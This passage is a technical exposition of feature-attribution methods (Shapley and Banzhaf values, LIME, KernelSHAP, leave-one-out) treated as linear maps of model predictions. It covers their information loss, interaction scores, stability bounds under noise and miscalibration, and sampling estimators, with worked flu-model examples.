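A summary matrix has d rows, so its rank is at most d. At least 2^d − d independent directions of v therefore have no effect on the scores. Together they form the null space of A. With three features, it has at least 5 of the 8 dimensions, and with ten features at least 1,014 of 1,024. One of these directions is harmless: for any summary with the dummy property, adding the same number to every prediction changes no score. Others separate models that work quite differently. Compare the flu model with an alternative:

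| | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Alternative | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the alternative model, fever adds 0.4 on its own, cough adds 0.3, and their pairwise interaction term is zero. Both models have the same Shapley values (0.433, 0.333, 0.033) and the same Banzhaf values (0.425, 0.325, 0.025). A doctor therefore cannot determine from these scores whether fever alone would have raised the prediction by 0.2 or by 0.4.

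Kleinberg and Weiss (1985) studied games with the same Shapley values in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference lies in the null space, the set of games whose Shapley values are all zero. Kleinberg and Weiss split this space into simpler parts that stay the same when the players are renumbered. Béal, Manea and colleagues describe several sets of games, each of which spans the null space. Every v with given Shapley values is the sum of an additive v with those values and a combination of games from any one of these sets.

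Computing a second summary recovers some of what the first one lost. Leave-one-out gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) for the original flu model and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the alternative, which distinguishes the two. But summaries that treat all features alike can't recover everything, even in combination. These include every semivalue and LIME with any kernel based on subset size. In such summaries, A_{i,S} depends only on the size of S and on whether S contains i, so the results depend only on the average prediction, at each subset size, over the subsets that contain each feature. That gives d averages for each size from 1 to d − 1, plus the predictions on the empty and full sets, for a total of d(d − 1) + 2 numbers. With ten features the total is 92, so the 1,024 predictions can change in 932 independent directions without changing any of these summaries.

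The smallest example has four features. The predictions on {1, 2} and {3, 4} rise by 0.1, those on {1, 3} and {2, 4} fall by 0.1, and all others stay the same. Every feature belongs to one pair whose prediction rises and one whose prediction falls, so the changes cancel in every score, whatever weight the summary gives to pairs.

### Measuring the loss

Kumar and colleagues propose accompanying each Shapley value with a warning, the Shapley residual. They picture the feature subsets as the corners of a cube, with an edge from S to S ∪ {i} for each marginal contribution. For feature i, they write its marginal contributions on its own edges and zero on all others. They then use least squares to fit numbers at the corners so that the differences along the edges approximate these values. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, proved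 that the fitted number at the full set minus the one at the empty set is the Shapley value of feature i. The Shapley residual is the edge values minus the fitted differences. It is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every subset.

In the original flu model, the residuals of fever and cough each have length 0.32, and that of headache has length 0.06. In the alternative model, all three have length 0.06. The interaction can therefore be detected from the residuals, but not from the Shapley values.

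Residuals can also show which features interact with each other. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) in both the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃. In the second model, features 2 and 3 have nonzero residuals that sum to zero, which means they interact only with each other.

The calculation needs every entry of v, which Kumar and colleagues say limits it to about 20 to 30 features. They also leave open whether people make better decisions when they see residuals.

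A simpler check is to compute the share of the variance in v that the best additive model explains. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for this share. With equal weights on all subsets, it is 85% for the original flu model, 99% for the alternative and 0% for the rejected applicant in the admissions example. Anyone who computes the scores by regression can report it with almost no extra computation. It does not show which features interact, but a low share means the scores describe the predictions poorly.

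### The impossibility theorem

The null space describes the information lost in going from v to φ. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attributions can also fail because v lacks the information a user wants. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output, and the theorem gives conditions under which attributions can't answer such questions.

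It covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline distribution, which is efficiency under marginal removal. Linear has a narrower meaning here than φ = Av. It means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values with marginal removal satisfy both conditions, as do integrated gradients. Conditional removal can violate linearity. In the earlier example of x₁ + 3x₂ with correlation α, it gives feature 1 a score of 1 + α instead of 1.

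The theorem also assumes that the question concerns an interval around the feature's current value, and that the baseline distribution sometimes produces nearby values outside that interval. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour inside the interval, it contains every continuous way of continuing that behaviour outside with two linear pieces. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

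A test that uses only the attributions to distinguish any two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling, does no better than guessing in the worst case. Its worst-case detection rate is no higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate.

A model with a single feature, income, illustrates the proof. Income's score is the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. Two such models can make the same prediction at the applicant's income, even if one rises with income near that value and the other falls. We can also make their average predictions equal by adjusting the models at incomes further away. Both models then give income the same score, although a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's prediction in the first model and a slightly lower income would raise it in the second.

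A different summary matrix would not recover the slope, because v has only two entries in this example, the average prediction and the applicant's prediction, and neither contains that information. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value give the same score as the Shapley value. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful about which questions we use attributions to answer, but it gives no reason to prefer one matrix to another. Leave-one-out does directly measure how the prediction changes when a feature is hidden.

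The theorem is about the worst case, and trained models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight tabular and image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would help and at finding features to which the model was locally sensitive. They recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, which takes more computation but answers the applicant's question directly.

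The two properties in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem are compatible, and Shapley values have both. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem is therefore misleading, because it says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict of that kind. Its computer-checked proof shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. That conflict arises because equally good models can produce different rankings of the same features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study what can be inferred from the scores about a single model.

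### Scores for groups of features

The most direct way to shrink the null space is to report scores for groups as well as single features. Gevaert and Saeys describe several of these interaction scores, all linear in v, so each group adds a row to A. In the flu example, the row for fever and cough has the entry 1/2 for subsets with both features or neither, and −1/2 for subsets with exactly one. The pair's score is 0.45, which is its own term of 0.4 plus half of the triple's 0.1. With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices for pairs both use this row.

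| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and pair indices | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.8 |

The Shapley interaction index adds information to the Shapley values, which already account for the whole change of 0.8. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the 0.8 among single features and pairs. It gives each single feature only its own term and splits the triple's term equally among the three pairs. Gevaert and Saeys think this can suit machine learning better, because part of a model's behaviour belongs to a pair of features.

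Pair scores also reveal the four-feature change that leaves every symmetric summary of single features unchanged. The change raises the scores of {1, 2} and {3, 4} by 0.1 and lowers those of {1, 3} and {2, 4} by 0.1.

With ten features, adding all pairs increases the number of scores from 10 to 55, which still leaves at least 969 independent directions in which v can change without changing any score. Adding all triples brings the total to 175 scores. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, give a formula that recovers every v_S from the interaction scores of all 2^d subsets. Keeping all of these scores loses nothing, but the explanation then contains as many numbers as v. They argue that stopping at pairs or triples is often enough, and cite earlier work by Bordt and von Luxburg that found hardly any higher-order interactions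 in explanations of single predictions. If that holds for a given model, a few dozen scores may capture most of v.

Pair scores can cancel in the same way as single scores. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players, which works like an alarm that sounds when at least two of three sensors detect smoke. If the third sensor detects no smoke, both of the others must detect it for the alarm to sound, so their interaction is 1. If the third sensor detects smoke, either of the others is enough, and their interaction is −1. The pair's Banzhaf and Shapley interaction scores both average these two cases, giving zero. Only the triple's score of −2 shows that the sensors interact.

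## How errors and changes in the predictions reach the attributions

The predictions in v are rarely exact. Language models vary from run to run, marginal removal averages over a limited number of replacement rows, and classifiers can be far too confident on inputs with hidden features. People also compare explanations of two similar inputs, or of two versions of a model. In each case there are two prediction vectors, v and v'. Under a linear summary their attributions differ by

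Av' − Av = A(v' − v)

so only the matrix and the difference between the vectors matter.

Suppose the full prediction in the flu example is 1.0 instead of 0.9. Every leave-one-out score rises by 0.1, because the full prediction has a weight of 1 in each row. Every Shapley value rises by 0.033 and every Banzhaf value by 0.025, while the include-one scores stay the same. An error in the prediction with everything hidden would change every include-one score by the full size of the error but would not affect the leave-one-out scores.

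### Two bounds on the change

Lin and colleagues give two upper bounds on how far the attributions can move. Both measure the movement by the length of the change in φ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first bound also uses the length of the change in v:

‖Av' − Av‖ ≤ ‖A‖₂ ‖v' − v‖

The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A can stretch any vector. The second bound uses the largest change in any single prediction:

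‖Av' − Av‖ ≤ ‖A‖₁,∞ max_S |v'_S − v_S|

To calculate ‖A‖₁,∞, add up the absolute values of the entries in each row, square these sums, add the squares and take the square root. We call it the row-sum norm. Smaller norms give stronger guarantees. For ten features they are:

| Summary | Spectral norm | With d = 10 | Row-sum norm | With d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | √(d + 1) | 3.32 | 2√d | 6.32 |
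| Shapley value | √(2/d) | 0.45 | 2√d | 6.32 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(d/2−1) | 0.06 | 2√d | 6.32 |
| RISE | √((d + 1)/2^d) | 0.10 | √d | 3.16 |

Norms are only comparable between summaries that meet the same conditions, because a small norm does not by itself make a summary better. A matrix of zeros has a norm of zero but explains nothing, and halving every score halves both norms. RISE has half the row-sum norm of the others because it never subtracts the predictions without a feature, which is also why it gives credit to irrelevant features.

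### Why the Banzhaf and Shapley values have the smallest norms

Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest spectral norm of all semivalues, and that leave-one-out and include-one tie for the largest.

No bounded linear summary, symmetric or not, has a smaller spectral norm than the Banzhaf value. Each row of a bounded summary has 2^(d−1) entries that add up to 1 and 2^(d−1) entries that add up to −1. Such a row is shortest when all its entries have the same size, as they do in the Banzhaf value. The spectral norm is at least the length of any row, and for the Banzhaf value it equals that length because the rows are orthogonal.

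Requiring efficiency rules out the Banzhaf value and raises the minimum spectral norm. Suppose the full prediction is too high by ε and the prediction with everything hidden is too low by ε. The error in v has length √2 ε, and under efficiency the sum of the scores must rise by 2ε. The change in the scores is shortest when they share this rise equally, at 2ε/d each, which gives a length of 2ε/√d. The change is therefore at least √(2/d) times as long as the error, so no efficient summary can have a spectral norm below √(2/d).

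Lin and colleagues show that the Shapley value reaches this minimum. Other summaries can reach it too. For example, with three features, averaging over only the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 gives the same spectral norm. Among bounded and efficient summaries, those that use a single order have the largest norm, which is 1.98 with ten features and approaches 2 as the number of features grows.

Efficiency thus prevents both very high and very low norms. With ten features, the norms of bounded and efficient summaries range from 0.45 to 1.98, and those of semivalues from 0.06 to 3.32. With 20 features, the Shapley value's norm is 0.32, about 160 times that of the Banzhaf value.

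### Random noise and the number of predictions

Much of the Banzhaf value's small norm comes from averaging over many predictions. If each prediction contains independent random noise with standard deviation s, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of s times the Euclidean length of that score's row. With ten features, this is 1.41s for leave-one-out, 0.22s for the Shapley value and 0.06s for the Banzhaf value.

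But the Shapley and Banzhaf values need 1,024 predictions, while leave-one-out needs 11. With 1,024 runs of the model, one could repeat each of those 11 predictions 93 times and average the results, which would reduce the noise in each leave-one-out score to 0.15s, less than for the Shapley value. If only one feature's score mattered, 512 runs for each of its two predictions would reduce the noise to 0.06s, the same as for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value's remaining advantage is that each run helps to determine all ten scores.

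Repeating a prediction only removes random noise. If a deterministic model gives a misleading prediction when one feature is hidden, it gives the same prediction every time, and the error carries over to that feature's leave-one-out attribution. Averaging over many subsets can reduce such errors if they do not all shift the attribution in the same direction.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied noise in data valuation, a related problem that scores training examples instead of input features. In data valuation, v_S is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training a neural network involves randomness, so training twice on the same examples gives different accuracies.

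The safety margin of a semivalue is the length of the smallest change in v that can reverse the order of two examples. The definition covers only pairs for which, at every subset size, adding the better example gives an average accuracy at least τ higher than adding the other. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues. With ten examples, its margin is 16 times that of leave-one-out, while the Shapley value's margin is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out.

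In an experiment with 20 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and Jia computed the scores in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The scores were estimated from a limited number of subsets, and Wang and Jia's proposed estimator for the Banzhaf value uses every evaluated subset for every example, so part of the gap may come from the estimator and not from the matrix.

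A stable ranking is also not always more useful. Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight, worse on four and equally well on one. On a fraud dataset, the Banzhaf value had an F1 score of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value. The F1 score combines the share of mislabelled examples that are found with the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled.

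### When every prediction may be slightly wrong

The absolute values of the weights in each row of a bounded summary add up to 2, so every bounded summary has a row-sum norm of 2. If each prediction is off by at most ε, each score is off by at most 2ε. With d scores, the Euclidean norm of the change is at most 2√d ε.

Leave-one-out can reach this limit. If the full prediction is too high by ε and every prediction with one feature hidden is too low by ε, every score is too high by 2ε. With ten features, the change in the score vector has a length of about 6.32ε.

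For the Banzhaf value, no pattern of errors comes close to that. Ten features give 1,024 predictions, and if each is off by at most ε, the error in v has a length of at most 32ε. Multiplying by the spectral norm, 1/16, shows that the error in all ten scores together has a length of at most 2ε. This bound is the same for any number of features. For the Shapley value with ten features, a longer calculation gives a bound of 2.42ε. The methods therefore differ in their worst cases, even though their row-sum norms are identical.

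Lin and colleagues computed both norms for LIME's regression and found them similar to those of the Banzhaf value. Their kernel widths differ from those in the software, but the norms are also similar with the software's image and text weights. With ten features, the Banzhaf matrix has a spectral norm of 0.0625 and its distance from LIME's matrix is 0.09, as we saw earlier, so LIME's spectral norm is at most 0.0625 + 0.09, or about 0.15. This assumes that every subset enters the regression once and that the regression has no penalty.

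### Changing the input

People expect two nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical explanations. Whether they do depends first on the model. Lin and colleagues assume that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. They then prove that for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out

‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖ ≤ 2√d L ‖x' − x‖

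under baseline or marginal removal. Both inputs get the same replacements for their hidden features, so each v_S also changes by at most L times the distance. The row-sum norm supplies the factor 2√d. For the Banzhaf value, the argument in the previous section allows us to replace it with 2.

Conditional removal adds a second source of change, because a slight change in a patient's recorded height also changes the plausible replacements for their hidden weight. The bound then contains L + 2BM instead of L, where B is the largest possible size of a prediction and M measures how quickly the distribution of replacements shifts as the known features change. M is zero if the features are independent, but it can be very large if they are strongly correlated.

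Lin and colleagues tested the theorem with a logistic regression on four synthetic features. They perturbed each of 50 inputs 50 times at each of 50 perturbation sizes and recorded the largest change in the Shapley values. The changes stayed below the bound and were larger under conditional removal than under the other two methods. When two features were identical, the bound for conditional removal was infinite, although the observed changes were modest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious, because L measures the model's steepest slope anywhere, not its slope near one input.

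The theorem suggests that a smoother model should have more stable explanations. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, is one way to make a model smoother. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of it on a wine-quality dataset and three image datasets. With more weight decay, the attributions changed less when the input changed. Test accuracy barely changed on three of the four datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They evaluated all 2,048 subsets of the 11 wine features, so the gain in stability on that dataset can't be an artefact of sampling subsets.

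### Changing the model

A second theorem covers two models, f and f', that explain the same input:

‖φ(f') − φ(f)‖ ≤ 2√d max |f' − f|

If compressing a model changes none of its outputs by more than 0.01, no score can change by more than 0.02.

Under baseline and marginal removal, the maximum is taken over inputs that include unrealistic combinations of features, while under conditional removal it is taken only over realistic inputs.

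Lin and colleagues compare two logistic regressions, one with the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with 0, 5, 3 and 1. If the first two features are always equal in the data, both models make the same prediction for every realistic input. The two models' Shapley values were almost identical under conditional removal, but could differ greatly under baseline and marginal removal.

Someone who wants to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature can leave its behaviour on real inputs unchanged and alter it only on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP will test. No choice of A protects against this, because the altered predictions are already in v. Conditional removal does protect against it, but gives a weaker guarantee when the input changes.

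The theorem also led Lin and colleagues to test explanations by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. If an explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should resemble the original less as more layers are randomized. On the wine data, the correlation between the original and new attributions fell to near zero for the removal-based methods once the whole network was random. It stayed around 0.5 for two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

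Lin and colleagues' bound does not imply this result, though they say it suggests it. The bound guarantees that small changes in the model cause small changes in the attributions, but a large change in the model could still leave the attributions unchanged. The experiment is useful evidence because the theorem does not rule this out.

### Miscalibration as an error in v

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 70% should be correct. A classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs and badly calibrated on photographs with grey patches, which were not in its training data. If we write the predictions as v = v* + e, where v* contains the calibrated probabilities and e the errors, the attributions are Av* + Ae.

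If a summary treats all features alike, errors that depend only on the number of hidden features shift every score by the same amount. For example, if the flu model's predictions with one intact feature are all 0.1 too high, the Shapley values don't change, every Banzhaf value falls by 0.025 and every include-one score rises by 0.1. The ranking of the features can change only if the errors differ between subsets of the same size.

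Decker and colleagues analyse the effect of calibration on global explanations, which describe a feature's importance over a whole dataset. They define the predictive power of a subset S as the amount by which the model's average loss falls when the features in S are intact instead of hidden. For the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective of classifiers, they prove that

predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

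The baseline bias measures how far the prediction with all features hidden is from the actual class frequencies. The information term is the mutual information between the predictions on S and the true labels, or how much knowing the predictions reduces uncertainty about the labels. The calibration error measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from the true class frequencies, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

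The bias is the same for every S, so it cancels in any summary with the dummy property. The calibration error does not generally cancel, so poor calibration on the subsets that contain a feature can make that feature look unimportant, even if the predictions on those subsets carry a lot of information about the label.

### One temperature for each level of hiding

The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.88. If T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same.

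A single temperature fitted to intact inputs may not suit inputs with hidden features. Decker and colleagues therefore propose ReCalX, which fits several temperatures according to the share of features hidden. In an earlier paper, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, describe the procedure step by step:

1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% hidden into ten equal bins.
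2. For each bin, take 200 validation inputs and hide ten random sets of features of the appropriate size in each.
3. Choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on these 2,000 altered inputs.
4. When computing an explanation, apply to each prediction the temperature of its bin.

ReCalX changes the predictions v but not the linear map A. It keeps the model's ranking of the classes for each subset, but it can change how subsets in different bins compare, which can change the order of the features. It also applies a new temperature to the full prediction, so the scores explain the recalibrated probability rather than the original one.

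The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of hiding, for image classifiers on ImageNet with hidden regions set to zero.

| Model | Original | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

A single temperature made the ViT model's calibration worse and raised the largest calibration error in seven of eight cases on tabular data. ReCalX lowered this error in every case, although only by 7% for one network on credit data. This reduction is expected, because ReCalX fits its temperatures by minimising the cross-entropy loss on altered inputs, and it does not show whether the explanations improve.

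Calibration also affects the summaries differently, because they rely on subsets of different sizes. On tabular data and for most of the image models, the errors grew as more features were hidden. This favours leave-one-out, which uses only nearly intact inputs. ResNet50 was an exception, as its errors were largest when few features were hidden.

### A bound that allows every possible result

Decker and colleagues also give a bound for the explanation of a single prediction. Let φ* be the explanation that a perfectly calibrated model would produce, and CE_max the largest calibration error on any subset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

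(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ))

They conclude from this that calibrating a model on intact inputs is not enough. But the bound is too loose to support any conclusion at the usual confidence levels. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a bounded summary gives scores between −1 and 1. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the left side can't exceed 4. At δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 4.9, so the bound holds for any two explanations, however bad the calibration. Even with perfect calibration, it drops below 4 only if δ is greater than 0.135.

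Averaging over inputs gives a more useful result. Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two probabilities can be for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the mean squared error of each v_S is at most half its calibration error. A bounded summary multiplies the mean squared error by at most 4, because the absolute values in each row add up to 2. The average of the left side is therefore at most 2 CE_max, without the last term.

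Taking the largest measured error for ResNet50 as CE_max gives 0.84 before ReCalX and 0.026 after it. The root-mean-square error in a score is then at most 0.91 before and 0.16 after. The bound of 0.91 is still too loose to be very informative, since the scores lie between −1 and 1, but the bound of 0.16 is a real constraint. It supports the recommendation to calibrate on altered inputs better than the original bound does.

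### Do recalibrated explanations improve?

To test this, Decker and colleagues computed Shapley values for 1,000 inputs from each of several tabular datasets, ranked the features by average importance, and retrained the model without the top ones. If the ranking is good, the retrained model should perform much worse. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the two rankings differed, ReCalX's led to the larger loss.

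This result shows that recalibration helps find features that carry information about the label. The result is weaker evidence about what the original model relies on, because the retrained model can learn to use other features. An engineer who wants to know why a model is overconfident may prefer the uncalibrated explanation, since recalibration removes some of that overconfidence.

The earlier paper compared explanations with maps of the image regions that people consider important. For DenseNet, recalibration raised the rank correlation with these maps from 0.164 to 0.240 for Shapley values and from 0.193 to 0.210 for LIME. For all three models tested, LIME matched the maps better before recalibration, and Shapley values matched them better afterwards. Errors in v can therefore affect a comparison of summaries. One possible reason is that the Shapley value gives more weight to inputs with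 almost everything hidden, where these models had their largest calibration errors. However, agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation describes the model correctly.

### Why leave-one-out looks stable in practice

On 200 ImageNet images, Decker and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes after a tiny change in the input. The table gives the average sensitivity before and after ReCalX, with hidden regions set to zero. They call leave-one-out "feature ablation".

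| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.434 → 1.364 | 0.965 → 0.825 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.174 → 0.952 | 1.465 → 1.125 | 0.716 → 0.602 |
| ViT | 1.498 → 1.155 | 1.399 → 1.279 | 1.041 → 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 → 0.963 | 1.434 → 1.222 | 1.140 → 0.922 |

ReCalX lowered every value. Part of this improvement could be trivial if the measure does not adjust for the size of the scores, because raising the temperature of an overconfident model moves its probabilities closer together and makes the scores smaller.

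Feature ablation had the lowest sensitivity for every model, before and after recalibration. The same was true when Decker and colleagues blurred the hidden regions instead of setting them to zero, and when they measured the maximum sensitivity instead of the average. For ResNet50 and SigLIP, the uncalibrated feature-ablation results are the same to three decimals under blurring and under zeros. Two different removal methods are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the table may contain a copying error.

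This is consistent with the theory, even though leave-one-out has by far the largest spectral norm. The spectral norm describes the worst possible pattern of errors, which a tiny change in an image is unlikely to produce. Such a change tends to move the full prediction and the predictions with one region hidden in the same direction. If all of them rise by 0.05, the leave-one-out scores do not change. The theorem on changed inputs uses the row-sum norm, which is the same for leave-one-out and the Shapley value, so it does not imply that leave-one-out will be less stable.

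Sampling noise probably also contributes a lot to the measured sensitivity of LIME and KernelSHAP. Feature ablation with a fixed baseline always gives the same scores for the same image. LIME and KernelSHAP use random subsets, so their scores for the same image differ between runs unless the random draws are the same. The sensitivity test counts this difference as a response to the changed input.

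KernelSHAP's four sensitivity values before recalibration are between 1.40 and 1.47, which is consistent with sampling noise. Many implementations of the measure divide the change in the explanation by the length of the original. If Decker and colleagues did so, an explanation made only of sampling noise would have a sensitivity of about √2, or 1.41, because two independent noise vectors are typically that many times their length apart. Sampling noise can't explain everything, though, since feature ablation has no sampling noise and still had values between 0.72 and 1.14.

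Running LIME and KernelSHAP twice on the unchanged image would show how much of their sensitivity is sampling noise. Lin and colleagues included such a check in their randomisation test by computing the original model's attributions twice and comparing them. Using the same subsets for the original and changed images would remove most of the noise from the comparison. Without either step, the sensitivity table does not show which summary matrix is most stable.

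## Estimating the attributions from a sample of subsets

An exact Shapley or Banzhaf value needs all 2^d predictions, so software usually evaluates only a sample of the subsets. LIME uses 1,000 altered images by default, or 5,000 altered texts or table rows. If v_m lists the predictions on m sampled subsets, the estimated scores are

φ̂ = Âv_m

where Â has d rows and m columns. The scores are still linear in the predictions, but the matrix now depends on which subsets the random draw picked, so repeated runs give different scores even if the model is deterministic.

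In the flu example, suppose we run the model with everything hidden, with everything intact and on two other subsets. KernelSHAP then looks for scores that add up to 0.8 and also reproduce the other two predictions:

| Sampled subsets | Fever | Cough | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2} | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| {1} and {1, 2} | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
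| All six | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

With {1} and {2}, headache gets 0.5 because it is assigned whatever remains of the 0.8 after fever and cough. These samples are tiny, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree with hundreds of subsets. It also affects comparisons. The Shapley values for "flu" and "no flu" are exact opposites, but their estimates are opposites only if both use the same subsets.

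### Sampling orders of arrival

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes the simplest estimator of Shapley values, which averages each feature's credits over a random sample of the d! feature orders.

Each order is equally likely, and averaging the matrices over all orders gives the Shapley matrix, so the estimate is unbiased. The scores also sum to the correct total in every run. In the flu example, fever's credit has a standard deviation of 0.236 across the six orders. The standard error is therefore 0.024 after 100 orders, and it takes 400 orders in total to halve that.

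This estimator uses its predictions inefficiently. Each order of the features needs d − 1 new predictions, and each of these is used to estimate only two scores, because it appears only in the marginal contributions of the feature just added and the feature added next. A regression uses every prediction to estimate every score.

### KernelSHAP's sampled regression

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the regression estimator in these steps:

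1. Evaluate the predictions with everything hidden and everything intact.
2. Draw m other subsets with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. This means drawing a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), and then any subset of that size.
3. Fit an additive model to the m predictions by ordinary least squares, while matching the two predictions from step 1 exactly.

Write z_k for the row of zeros and ones that describes the k-th sampled subset, and v_k for its prediction. Let G be the average of z_k z_kᵀ, let b be the average of z_k(v_k − v_∅), and let Δ = v_full − v_∅. The solution is

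φ̂ = G⁻¹[b − 1(1ᵀG⁻¹b − Δ)/(1ᵀG⁻¹1)]

where 1 is a column of ones. The sample enters through both G and b, which makes the estimator hard to analyse. Covert and Lee therefore also tried replacing G with its exact expected value, which depends only on d. The resulting estimator is unbiased. But when they ran both versions 250 times on a prediction from a census dataset, the original had almost no bias and a much lower variance, so they recommend the original.

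*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* explains the difference. For many estimators, the main part of the error in φ_i is the average over the sample of

(A_{i,S}/p(S)) (v_S − h(S))

minus the expected value of this expression. Here p(S) is the probability of drawing S, and h is a simple approximation of the predictions. The unbiased version amounts to a weighted average of predictions with h = 0, so its noise depends on the full size of v_S. For the regression, h is the best additive model, and only the part of v that this model misses causes noise.

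For fever in the flu example, the noise per sampled subset has a standard deviation of 0.43 with the weighted average and 0.32 with the regression. If we explain "no flu" instead, the weighted average's noise rises to 1.03, because most of the predictions for "no flu" are larger, while the regression's stays at 0.32.

### Too few subsets

The efficiency constraint fixes the sum of the scores, which leaves d − 1 unknowns. Each sampled subset supplies one equation, so the regression needs at least d − 1 subsets whose equations are independent. With fewer, different sets of scores fit the sample equally well. For example, if every sampled subset contains both fever and cough or neither of them, the regression can estimate the sum of their scores but not each score separately.

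A repeated subset adds no new equation. The complement of a subset already in the sample doesn't add one either, because once the total is known, the score of {2, 3} follows from that of {1}. In the flu example, two random draws fail to determine the scores a third of the time. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, conclude that KernelSHAP can't be strictly unbiased, because at any sample size there is some chance that it has no unique answer. This chance is usually negligible with a reasonable number of samples.

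LIME has no efficiency constraint and also fits a constant, so without its ridge penalty it would need d + 1 independent subsets to determine the scores. The penalty makes the solution unique even with a single altered input. But if two features are always both present or both absent in the sampled subsets, the penalty gives them equal scores regardless of the model's predictions.

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty deliberately. The method processes subsets in small batches and blends each batch's solution into a running estimate, and the penalty keeps the calculation from failing when a batch has many duplicates. On a bike-rental dataset, it took 8.5 seconds, compared with 12.6 for KernelSHAP, and its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with KernelSHAP's. Stronger smoothing adds some bias.

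### When the sampling rule changes the target

Suppose an estimator draws subsets with probability p(S) and gives each sampled subset a weight r(S) in the regression. As the sample grows, the average weighted squared error approaches

Σ_S p(S) r(S) (β_0 + Σ_{i in S} β_i − v_S)²

The effective kernel is therefore p(S)r(S). Any sampling rule that can draw every subset to which a kernel w gives positive weight can be used to estimate the summary for w, with r(S) = w(S)/p(S). The choice of rule affects the size of the error, but not the value the estimate converges to as the sample grows. KernelSHAP draws subsets in proportion to its kernel, so r is constant and the regression needs no weights.

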